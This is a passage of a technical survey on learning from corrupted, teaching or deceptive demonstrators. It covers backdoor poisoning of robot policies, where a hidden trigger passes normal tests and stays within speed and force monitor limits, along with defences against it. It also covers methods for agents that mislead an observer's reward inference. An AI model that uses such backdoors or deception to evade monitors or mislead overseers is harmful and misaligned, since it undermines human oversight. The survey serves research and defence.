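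The researchers tested Robust Behaviour Cloning on four simulated robots. For the one-legged Hopper, they used 60,000 records and corrupted up to 20% of the actions. Throughout that range, the robust method performed almost as well as ordinary cloning on clean data, while ordinary cloning on the corrupted data failed badly. When 15% of the records were corrupted, ordinary cloning still failed even with more data. The robust method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as cloning on clean data to reach 95% of the expert's performance.

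In the experiments, the corrupted records were chosen at random, and their actions were either extreme values or uniformly random. The theory allows for a much cleverer adversary, which the experiments did not test.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The main theorem assumes a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's policy, π_E. It states that, with high probability, the average over the states the expert visits of

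‖π̂(· | s) − π_E(· | s)‖²

is at most a constant times ln(|Π|/δ)/N + τ. The distance between the two policies is 0 in a state where they behave identically and 1 where they never choose the same action. δ sets the chance that the bound fails, and τ is the value that the objective reaches.

The first term is the usual error from learning from limited data. With a thousand candidates, δ = 0.05 and 60,000 records, it is about 0.00017. Liu and colleagues explain that one part of τ is proportional to 1/b, and so to ε, and another comes from imperfect optimisation. At ε = 0.1, the part of τ due to corruption could be hundreds of times larger than the first term, and more data would not reduce it.

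A small final value of the objective does not guarantee an accurate policy, although they argue that it does. Suppose the commuter always makes the same choice at each junction, none of her records is false, and each batch holds three records. A policy copies her perfectly except at junctions that make up 20% of the log, where it almost always turns the wrong way. A batch contains none of those junctions with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and the policy's loss on such a batch is zero. In a long log, more than half of the batches have zero loss, so no rival can achieve a positive median. The objective therefore has the same value for this policy as for a perfect copy, although the policy's average error is nearly 0.2. The bound needs a term of order ε even when the objective reaches zero. Neural networks that fit most of the records usually fit the other uncorrupted ones too, which may be why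 the experiments went much better than this example would suggest.

A guarantee without this flaw would still average over the states the expert visits. A policy that is completely wrong in 0.1% of them adds only 0.001 to the average, even if those are the level crossings. A second theorem converts the average into lost reward, and its proof gives a limit of

2/(1 − γ)² × √(average error),

for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. With γ = 0.9 and an average error of 0.001, the policy could lose as much as 6.3 out of a maximum total of 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 632 out of a maximum of 100, so it says nothing. An error that barely changes the first bound can therefore be very expensive.

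Such errors are also the easiest for an adversary to cause. If 60 of 60,000 records show level crossings, an adversary who can alter any 6,000 records can corrupt all 60 while leaving most of the data intact.

### Judging whole demonstrations

An adversary who contributes complete demonstrations leaves a different pattern in the data, since all of its records come from the same source. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to M, the number of demonstrations the user is willing to trust. For any set of weights, the learner fits the highest-entropy policy that matches the weighted feature averages. It then chooses the weights that minimize this entropy.

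The method favours demonstrations that agree with each other. If M = 2 and two drivers always take the motorway while a third always takes the back road, trusting the first two gives an entropy of zero. Trusting the third driver and one of the others gives ln 2, or about 0.69, so the learner drops the third driver.

In a small grid world, the method gave zero weight to an adversarial demonstration when two correct ones were also present. It could identify random demonstrations even when they outnumbered the correct ones, because random actions raise the entropy. Adversarial demonstrations were harder to identify. In two simple control tasks, Mountain-Car and Acrobot, every method tested produced nearly random behaviour once most demonstrations were adversarial.

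Demonstrators can easily fake consistency, so an honest majority may not be enough to protect the learner. Suppose ten honest drivers each take the motorway on 80% of their trips, and two colluding drivers always take the back road. With M = 10, trusting the ten honest drivers gives an entropy of 0.50, and including the colluders would raise it. A cautious user might set M = 2. The lowest entropy is then zero, which the learner reaches by trusting only the colluders.

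With a small set of trusted demonstrations, a learner can do without an honest majority. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) trains a classifier to distinguish trusted trajectories from those in the main, partly corrupted data set. If the classifier gives a trajectory probability d of being from the trusted set, the trajectory gets a weight of d/(1 − d), which estimates how much more common it is in clean data than in the main data set. The method limits each weight to between 0.001 and 2.

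When a fraction α of the data is corrupt, the true weight of a clean trajectory can be as high as 1/(1 − α). The error bound is independent of α only if the upper limit on the weights is at least that large. A limit of 2 is therefore enough for corruption of up to 50%, while 80% corruption would need a limit of 5.

In simulated robot tasks, the weighted method kept more than 80% of its clean-data performance when up to 60% of the trajectories were corrupted. Ordinary cloning lost roughly 0.8 percentage points for each point of corruption, which would leave it with about half of its clean-data performance at 60% corruption. The corruption consisted of noise in the states or actions, shuffled observations and reversed rewards. None of it was designed to fool the classifier by resembling clean behaviour.

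Dasgupta (2023) warned in *Divide and Repair* that an adversary could keep a trajectory close to the clean ones but insert a few wrong moves at key states. His method splits each trajectory into parts and compares each part with demonstrations that are guaranteed to be clean, so it can keep the sound parts and discard the rest. The comparison still needs clean examples of the situations the adversary has targeted.

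### Poisoned robot demonstrations

Attackers can also target a situation that the expert never encounters. In a backdoor attack, the policy learns to associate a trigger, such as an unusual object in view, with behaviour that the attacker wants, and it behaves normally when the trigger is absent. A bound like that of Liu and colleagues averages over the states the expert visits, which include none with the trigger. A policy could therefore satisfy the bound and still do whatever the attacker wants when the trigger appears.

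Three studies have measured how much poisoned data this takes. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, used a simulated racing car. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested two commercial industrial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, on sorting and packing. (This is a different group from the one that developed CAIL.)

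| Study | Poisoned share | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues, simulated car | 2.3% of frames | Average reward 839, compared with 841 for a clean policy | Chose the attacker's action in 96% of frames |
| Huang and colleagues, real robot arm | 1% of demonstrations | 48 of 80 tasks completed, compared with 50 of 80 for a clean policy | Completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the instructed one in 72 |
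| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, two industrial arms | 10% of demonstrations, or five episodes | 37 of 40 tasks completed | Carried out the attacker's behaviour in 36 of 40 trials |

The racing study poses the most difficulty for methods that look for bad actions. The attacker edited only the images, so each poisoned record still shows the expert's correct action for the road ahead. The harm comes from the policy learning to associate the trigger with that action. A policy trained without poisoning chose the attacker's action in 31% of the triggered frames, since that action was common anyway. Kalra and colleagues conclude that ordinary performance tests are not enough, because a compromised policy scores almost as well as a clean one.

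In the study that reported the 1% result, the attacker controlled the training procedure as well as some of the data, and so had much more power than someone who can only contribute demonstrations. In simulation, this attacker made the robot complete the substituted task in 78.2% of triggered trials, averaged over four models. Earlier attacks that only mixed poisoned demonstrations into ordinary training achieved this in at most 15.5% of triggered trials, but they made the robot fail its instructed task in 70% to 94%, depending on the attack and the model. An attacker who can contribute only a few demonstrations can apparently cause failures far more easily than direct a long sequence of movements.

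The industrial study gives no results for a policy trained on clean data, so the 37 successes in 40 do not show whether poisoning reduced normal performance. The attack made the robot drop an item while lifting it. The movement stayed within the arm's speed and force limits, so a safety monitor that checks only those limits would have allowed it.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also built a defence that runs while the robot works. It has three steps:

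1. Use clean examples to mark the parts of the camera image that matter for the task.
2. Look in the rest of the image for regions that strongly attract the policy's attention.
3. Remove any suspicious region before the image reaches the policy.

With the trigger present, the defended robot completed the sorting task in five runs out of five. The study also reports that the attack still occurred in one run out of five, and does not reconcile the two counts. Retraining the policy on a little clean data did much worse, with attacks in three or four runs out of five and no completed tasks. On a small on-board computer, the defence slowed the robot slightly, from 32 to 29 task cycles in ten minutes.

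These samples are very small, so even five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, at the 95% confidence level. The defence also assumes that the trigger is in the background. An attacker could put it on an object the robot has to handle, where the defence doesn't alter the image, or use a phrase in the instructions as the trigger.

Huang and colleagues found that general-purpose defenses were weak against their attack. In one simulated setting, further training on clean data reduced the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 73.4%, and blurring the images reduced it to 72.6%. Both also made the robot worse at its normal tasks, so part of the reduction may reflect clumsier movement. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a more targeted defense that needs no retraining. It looks for a small image region whose removal returns the policy's internal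 uncertainty to its normal range. They report that it reduced successful attacks and preserved normal performance.

### Tracing results back to demonstrations

Another approach is to judge a demonstration by its effect on the trained policy. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model's behaviour would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions to estimate how each demonstration affects a robot's success rate.

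They first train a policy on all the demonstrations and record it performing the task. Each of these test runs, or rollouts, gets a score R of 1 for success or −1 for failure. Apart from a scaling factor for length, the score of a demonstration is the average over rollouts of

R × Σ I((s′, a′), (s, a)),

where the sum covers every pair (s′, a′) in the rollout and every pair (s, a) in the demonstration. I estimates how much extra weight on the demonstrated pair would raise the log-probability of the robot's action a′ in state s′. A demonstration thus gets credit for encouraging what the robot did in successful runs and blame for encouraging what it did in failed ones. If its total influence is 2 on a successful run and 5 on a failed one, its score is (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5. The method removes the demonstrations with the lowest scores.

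In one experiment, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. The demonstrators slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and lifted it in the rest. Changing how weight was distributed in the bin then made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. After CUPID selected the data using 25 rollouts, the success rate was between 84% and 88%. A method that scores demonstrations by predictability did poorly here because it gave the more varied lifting demonstrations low scores.

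*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rollouts with a few trusted validation demonstrations. Its method compares the change that each training pair would make to the policy with the change that each validation pair would make, using the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. A training pair's score is its highest cosine with any validation pair. The method averages these scores over each trajectory and keeps the trajectories with the highest averages. CAIL adjusts its weights with a similar comparison of gradients, but takes its trusted signal from a ranking.

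The researchers tested this on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts by a simulated robot to put a drink can in a bin, with ten successful attempts for validation. Of the data the method kept, 99.4% came from successful attempts. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.2% of trials, compared with 76.0% for the best competing selection method. When a real robot had to grasp a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%, respectively.

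Both methods address demonstrators who made mistakes or used unreliable techniques. A deliberate attacker can exploit both scores because they depend entirely on the trusted checks. If no rollout contains the trigger, the CUPID sum has no term for the failures the trigger causes. The images that Kalra and colleagues edited still show the right action for the road, so they could score as well as clean data.

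Averaging over a trajectory can hide harm in the same way. Suppose a poisoned episode has 95 steps that score 0.8 and five harmful steps that score −0.5. Its average is 0.735, so it ranks above an honest but clumsy episode that scores 0.6 throughout. The poisoned episodes in the industrial study were similar, with one altered segment in an otherwise normal demonstration. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot select the good parts of a trajectory. They chose whole trajectories because selecting individual steps kept too many near-identical ones, such as moments of grasping, and lost the variety that the policy needed.

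Testing can miss rare harm even when nobody is hiding it. If a fault appears in one run in a thousand, 25 rollouts will miss it 97.5% of the time, and 100 will miss it 90.5% of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. More rollouts do not help detect a fault whose trigger appears only when the attacker chooses.

CUPID can break a harmful association if the test conditions expose it. In another of its experiments, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, using a different direction if another book lay on top. Most demonstrations with a white background used the direction that was wrong when a book lay on top. The trained policy relied partly on the background and succeeded in 44% of trials. Agia and colleagues ran their rollouts against a white background, so failures counted against the demonstrations that had produced the association.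 With the demonstrations CUPID selected, the success rate rose to 84%. The white background acted much like an accidental trigger, and CUPID could deal with it because it was present in the test rollouts.

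## Demonstrators who act in order to teach

A commuter might take a slower route to show a new neighbour the town. Like a deceiver, she is acting for an observer, but she wants the observer to reach the right conclusion. Standard IRL would infer that she likes the slower route. A learner can avoid this mistake by assuming that she is teaching, but it makes other mistakes if she isn't.

### A game with a shared reward

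Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe teaching as a game between a human and a robot, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and later papers often call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. The human benefits from teaching, though the game doesn't require it, because a better-informed robot gets more reward for both of them.

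In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to act this way would learn only that θ is below 0.5 and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice for any θ between about 0.446 and 0.554.

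Her demonstration leads this robot to a better plan, even though the robot's resulting belief that θ is exactly 0.5 is slightly wrong. If the robot comes to expect such demonstrations, it will correctly infer that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, with a robot that used maximum-entropy IRL. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. They generated an instructive demonstration by choosing the path τ that maximised

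φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) denotes the path's feature totals, and θ is now the list of feature weights. φ_θ denotes the totals the robot would expect under those weights, and η sets how much teaching matters compared with immediate reward. In the paper's illustration, the resulting path visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 random reward functions, instructive demonstrations led to better robot behaviour and more accurate estimates than expert ones.

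Computing the best pair of strategies is hard in larger games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be fully rational. In the paper's solutions, the human still taught, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

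### How people teach

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people teach in this way. Their model teacher, who wants to convey a reward function R, chooses path j with a probability proportional to

P(R | j)^α,

where P(R | j) is the probability that an ordinary IRL observer would give R after seeing the path. The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher favours informative paths.

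In the first experiment, 59 online participants moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others, the teachers, for how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, one route showed more clearly than the other which goal the participant was heading for. Teachers took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group. Teachers also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, although the model had not predicted this.

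The second experiment had 58 participants and a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Teachers wandered over several safe colours and walked in loops, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people only doing the task. Teachers still won about as many points as the other group. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths, although it did not assume that anyone was teaching.

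People who train robots behave similarly. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) describes research in which teachers used feedback to communicate what they wanted, while the robots treated it as a reward. The paper suggests that this mismatch is systematic, so averaging over more feedback would not remove it.

### One detour, two readings

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about whether someone is teaching. They define two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

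- A literal human acts only for the reward, and a literal robot assumes that she does.
- A pedagogic human chooses actions that inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she does.

A variant of their example shows the difference. In a three-by-three grid, the middle square is lawn and the others are pavement. A delivery robot watches a woman go from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right. She can take two steps across the grass or four steps around it. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and crossing the grass adds 2 for wet shoes, so both routes total 4. If the grass is newly sown, crossing it adds another 10, and the robot must keep off it too. The robot initially assigns a one in four probability to the grass being newly sown.

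The woman goes round. A literal human would always go round new grass, and would go round ordinary grass half the time. The literal robot therefore puts the probability that the grass is new at

(1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2) = 0.4.

It concludes that she probably just preferred the path. The pedagogic robot assumes that she would have crossed ordinary grass to show that it was safe, so it concludes that the grass is certainly new and that she went around it to show this.

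The table shows how often each robot would guess correctly after one walk.

| Human | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 75% | 100% |
| Literal | 75% | 62.5% |

The literal robot guesses that the grass is ordinary whatever the woman does, so it is right three-quarters of the time. The pedagogic robot guesses wrong when a literal human happens to walk around ordinary grass.

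### Why the literal reading is more robust

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order in every game where human and robot share a payoff. Let U(H, R) be that payoff, with H₀ and R₀ the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality follows from a definition:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic human.
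2. H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with a literal robot, because she has adapted her behaviour to it.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so no other robot does better with a literal human.

A robot that takes a teacher literally therefore never does worse than one that treats a literal human as a teacher. This holds even if the human teaches imperfectly, as long as a literal robot does no worse with her teaching than without it.

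The theorem compares the two mistakes but does not cover how common each one is. In the lawn example, if a share q of people teach, the pedagogic robot is right 62.5 + 37.5q per cent of the time. It is right more often than the literal robot when more than a third of people teach.

### Tests with human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the human paths from the coloured-tile experiment. Each robot calculated the probability of each of the eight reward functions and guessed the most likely one. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. Surprisingly, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot even with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. With simulated teachers who followed its model, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one,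 as the theorem predicts.

One possible reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for 70.0% of those in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

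In another simulation, each person mixed the two kinds of behaviour. The pedagogic robot scored 97% when everyone used an equal mix and 90% when the mix varied between people as it did in the data. Even at 90% it would have beaten the literal robot, so these explanations are incomplete. Milli and Dragan suspect that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

Giving the pedagogic robot the mixed model, which predicted people's actions much better, did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how better predictions can even make inference worse. Three demonstrations come from people with goal A and six from people with goal B:

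| Goal | Demonstration x | Demonstration y | Demonstration z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model has these frequencies right. Another swaps the frequencies of y and z for goal B, which makes the data four times less likely. Only y is ambiguous. If the robot considers both goals equally likely beforehand, the accurate model gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after y, so it assigns a probability of 1/8 to all three correct answers. The inaccurate model gives goal B a probability of 2/3 after y and assigns a higher probability, 4/27, to all three correct answers.

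The inaccurate model does better because its error happens to offset the robot's mistaken assumption that the goals are equally common. If the robot correctly assumed that goal B was twice as common, the accurate model would score 4/27 and the inaccurate one 16/125. A better model of behaviour may therefore not help when another part of the inference is wrong.

### The case for reading more into each action

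A literal robot can be hard to correct. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks remain. One possible shape needs both at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

A human who wants the first shape puts her block at the side, which is also a reasonable move towards the second shape. If the robot initially gives the first shape probability b and reads her move literally, it can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes she is. When b is below one third, the new probability is below one half, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape, and no move of hers can prevent that mistake. The same formula gives the 0.4 in the lawn example.

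A pedagogic robot treats the side block as proof that she wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could just as easily have started on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies when every goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the reward. They argue that this reasoning makes the robot easier to control even if its model of the human is inaccurate.

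That control is useful only to someone who knows the signals. Suppose 90% of people want the second shape, and nobody is deliberately signalling. Half of those who want the second shape will start at the side, and the pedagogic robot will build the wrong shape for them. It succeeds for 55% of people, compared with 90% for the literal robot. If everyone knew the signals, the pedagogic robot would succeed every time.

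Designers can also use recordings to learn how people signal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help players build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs was planned. Models that assumed players were close to optimal predicted real players poorly. The researchers chose a model of players that combined imitation of recorded play with planning. Participants rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

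A robot can also ask for the demonstrations it needs. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person carries a coffee cup past a laptop, and the robot cannot tell whether the distance between them is unimportant or the person just didn't think to show it. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and asks for new demonstrations that take those features into account. In the paper's tests, people gave more informative demonstrations after such a request than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance.

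### When the reward is not shared

All these methods assume that the person wants the robot to succeed. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that a human has no incentive to lie in their version of the assistance game, because the robot's only aim is to maximise her payoff and misleading it would make it serve her less well. However, a navigation app serves many drivers, and a commuter who wants a back road to stay quiet gains by misleading the app.

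Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who learn to cooperate over many rounds. Their algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward from the best fixed pair of strategies. The assistant sees the true reward after every round, which is trusted evidence that demonstrations alone do not provide. The guarantee also requires the human's preferences in each round to be fixed before play begins. The researchers prove fundamental limits on learning when an adversary can choose those preferences in response to earlier rounds.

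*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) studies an agent that faces an opponent and can ask a human which move to make. The human may be unhelpful, either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worse move. The paper derives conditions under which asking still helps. As a simple illustration, suppose the agent would choose correctly 70% of the time by itself, and the human always knows the better move. Asking helps only if the chance that the human deliberately picks the worse move is below 30%.

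Milli and Dragan's ranking also depends on the shared payoff, because its second step requires that the human's adaptation to a literal robot not reduce U. A hostile human adapts to increase her own payoff, which may reduce the robot's.

Suppose a rival courier wants the delivery robot to get the lawn wrong, so she walks across new grass and goes round ordinary grass. The pedagogic robot is then wrong every time. One walk never changes the literal robot's guess, so it is still right 75% of the time, and an honest teacher could not improve on that. If everyone either taught or lied in this way, the pedagogic robot would do better than the literal one only if more than three quarters of people were honest.

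The courier can also mislead the literal robot, but she needs more detours. After two detours round ordinary grass, the robot assigns a 57% probability to the grass being new, and after seven it assigns 98%. A pedagogic robot that allows a 1% chance of a detour round ordinary grass reaches 97% after one. Users can correct such a responsive robot quickly, but it is also easier to deceive.

The robot cannot determine from the demonstrations whether the person it is watching shares its reward. A neighbour who is protecting new grass and a courier who is misleading the robot about ordinary grass walk exactly the same path. To tell them apart, the robot would have to inspect the lawn or ask someone with no stake in its route.

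## Agents that act to mislead reward inference

Engineers can compute deceptive behaviour in advance, whereas the courier who walks across new grass to fool a delivery robot is improvising. Forest rangers, for example, need patrol routes that protect animals without showing poachers where the animals are. Such an agent must earn reward while making an observer's IRL fail. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes this as the dual problem of IRL.

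*Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) states the problem in a general form by letting an agent's reward depend on what its observer believes. In the paper's example, robbers gain if they reach a bank while the police suspect another one, and lose if the police have guessed correctly. The robbers may therefore do best by first heading towards a bank they don't plan to rob. To plan such a route exactly, they would need to know what the police believe, how those beliefs change and how the police act on them. Many later methods supply part of this information by assuming that the observer runs a standard IRL algorithm.

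### Hiding the truth and showing something false

*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) builds on the military strategists Bell and Whaley's distinction between hiding the truth and misleading by showing something false, and tests a method of each kind.

An earlier study of hiding, *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), considers a radar that tracks a hostile target. The target sends interference and watches how the radar responds. The radar always picks the transmission that gives the clearest signal within a power budget. The target tries to infer that budget using a test from economics, which checks whether some budget would make all the observed responses optimal, and by how wide a margin.

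To spoil the inference, the radar departs from its budget by the smallest amount that shrinks this margin to a chosen level. In a simulation with 100 rounds of interference, small departures made the target's estimate much less reliable, and stronger concealment needed larger ones. The target already knew what the radar was trying to maximise, so the radar was hiding only a constraint, but an agent can hide a reward function in the same way, by giving up a little performance. Pattanayak and colleagues left to future work the case where the target knows about the masking.

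### Why a random agent still reveals its reward

A natural way to hide a preference is to act as randomly as one can afford. Maximum-entropy intentional randomisation, a method from 2006, finds the policy with the highest entropy among those that earn at least a chosen minimum reward. Chirra and colleagues prove that an observer using maximum-entropy IRL can still recover how the true reward ranks every possible policy. The proof has three steps:

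1. The randomiser trades entropy against reward. At the best trade-off, a number λ measures how much entropy one unit of reward is worth, and the chosen policy maximises entropy + λ × reward. This is the ordinary maximum-entropy policy for the reward λr.
2. Maximum-entropy IRL finds a reward r̃ whose maximum-entropy policy is the observed one, so λr and r̃ lead to the same policy.
3. Two rewards that lead to the same maximum-entropy policy rank all policies in the same order. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its ranking, so r and r̃ agree about which policies are better.

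The argument holds for any minimum above what purely random behaviour earns. In effect, the randomiser is a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator that chooses its own β, and Skalse and Abate's condition allows for a wrong value of β.

Suppose actions A, B and C give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the agent must average a reward of at least 0.9. The most random policy that does so weights an action with reward r by 9ʳ, which is 9 for A, 7.22 for B and 1 for C. It picks A 52% of the time, B 42% and C 6%. An observer who assumes β = 1 estimates that A's reward exceeds B's by ln(9/7.22), or 0.22, and C's by ln 9, or 2.20. Both estimates are 2.2 times the true gap, so the observer ranks the actions correctly.

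Randomising slows the observer down. A's expected lead over B exceeds the usual 95% margin of error after about 340 observed choices. If the agent needs to earn only 0.7, it can pick A 37.5% of the time and B 36.2%, and A's expected lead over B then takes about 17,000 choices to exceed that margin. But the observer still needs only about 200 choices to tell that A is better than C, which may be all it needs to know.

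The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's occupancy measure exactly. Chirra and colleagues give a bound for limited data, but it depends on the number of candidate policies. That number is infinite if policies can be random, so their experiments are better evidence for the limited-data case. They gave an observer ten demonstrations from the randomiser and computed the best policy under the reward the observer inferred. That policy earned almost as much as the truly optimal one, even when the randomiser's own minimum reward was very low.

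### Maximising an anti-reward

Chirra and colleagues' alternative, Max Misinformation, shows the observer something false. It gives the agent an anti-reward, a second reward function that favours behaviour unlike the optimal policy. The agent then solves

maximise the expected anti-reward, subject to expected real reward ≥ E_min,

where E_min is the minimum it must earn. With known transition probabilities, this is a linear program over occupancy measures.

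In the three-action example, let the anti-reward be 0 for A and 1 for B and C. The solution is to pick B every time, which earns exactly 0.9, a tenth less than the agent could have earned. Each use of C would require nine uses of A to make up the lost reward. An observer who sees only B concludes that B is the best action and has no reason to think that A is better than C.

One version of the anti-reward compares occupancy measures and gives a low value to whatever the optimal policy does often. Another is defined on single actions and equals −ln π\*(a | s), where π\* is a nearly optimal policy, so likely actions get low anti-rewards. Chirra and colleagues illustrate this second version with three end states whose rewards are 1, 2 and 3 and whose anti-rewards are 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15.

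Each of those three figures equals 6.15 minus twice the real reward, so an agent that maximises them is trying to earn as little as it is allowed to. In the three-action example, always picking B, picking A 90% of the time and C the rest, and following the randomiser's policy all earn 0.9. They therefore get the same anti-reward, though two of them reveal that A is best. The same thing happens over many steps if π\* is a maximum-entropy policy and both totals use the same discount factor. How well this version hides the reward then depends on which of the tied policies the software happens to find.

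Max Misinformation also makes the agent predictable, because its policies always take the same action in the same state. Poachers who misjudge why rangers patrol a valley can still learn when the rangers will be there. Chirra and colleagues suggest preparing several deceptive policies and picking one at random for each patrol. Each policy earns at least E_min, so the mixture does too. In their tests, the mixture hid the reward about as well as a single policy.

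### How much the observer recovered

Chirra and colleagues tested both approaches in four kinds of simulated environment:

- random decision problems with 28 to 40 states;
- Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes in the ice;
- Four Rooms, a grid whose rooms differ in value;
- Cyber Security, in which an administrator switches between network configurations to keep attackers out.

The observer used maximum-entropy IRL and knew the agent's occupancy measure exactly. Two measures compare the inferred reward with the true one. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. The EPIC distance first removes some differences that do not affect which policy is best, such as scale. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Good concealment therefore means a low correlation and a high distance. Each cell below gives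 the correlation followed by the distance.

| Environment | Randomiser | Anti-reward from single actions | Anti-reward from occupancy measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 0.98 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.77 / 0.33 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.64 | 0.46 / 0.52 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 / 0.46 | 0.14 / 0.65 | 0.26 / 0.61 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 / 0.29 | 0.05 / 0.69 | 0.16 / 0.64 |
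| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.67 |
| Cyber Security | 0.09 / 0.70 | 0.22 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.51 |

The last column uses the Wasserstein distance, one of eight variants the researchers tried for occupancy measures. None was best in every case.

In the first five rows, the anti-reward hid much more than randomising did, but every correlation was still positive and no distance exceeded 0.69. The observer inferred a reward that was only weakly related to the true one, not its opposite. An agent that tries to convey a false reward may therefore do little more than conceal the true one well.

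In Cyber Security, by contrast, the randomiser revealed less than either anti-reward, although Chirra and colleagues write that their method did better in every environment. The figure of 0.09 is also odd because their theorem implies that the observer should recover the full ranking of policies. Perhaps the software did not reach the exact solution. A reward can also correlate poorly with the true one and still rank policies correctly. The test with ten demonstrations, which included Cyber Security, favours the second explanation, because the policy inferred from the randomiser's behaviour was close to optimal there too. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that the true reward is hidden.

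Chirra and colleagues also compared their method with one based on differential privacy, which adds random noise to the agent's estimates of how good each action is. The single-action anti-reward did about as well as the noise on random problems, with a correlation of 0.30 against 0.31, and slightly better in Four Rooms and Frozen Lake. The anti-reward based on occupancy measures did worse than the noise in all three settings. Max Misinformation has a clearer advantage in letting its user set a minimum reward, whereas the agent's reward varied widely from run to run with added noise.

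### Choosing the false belief

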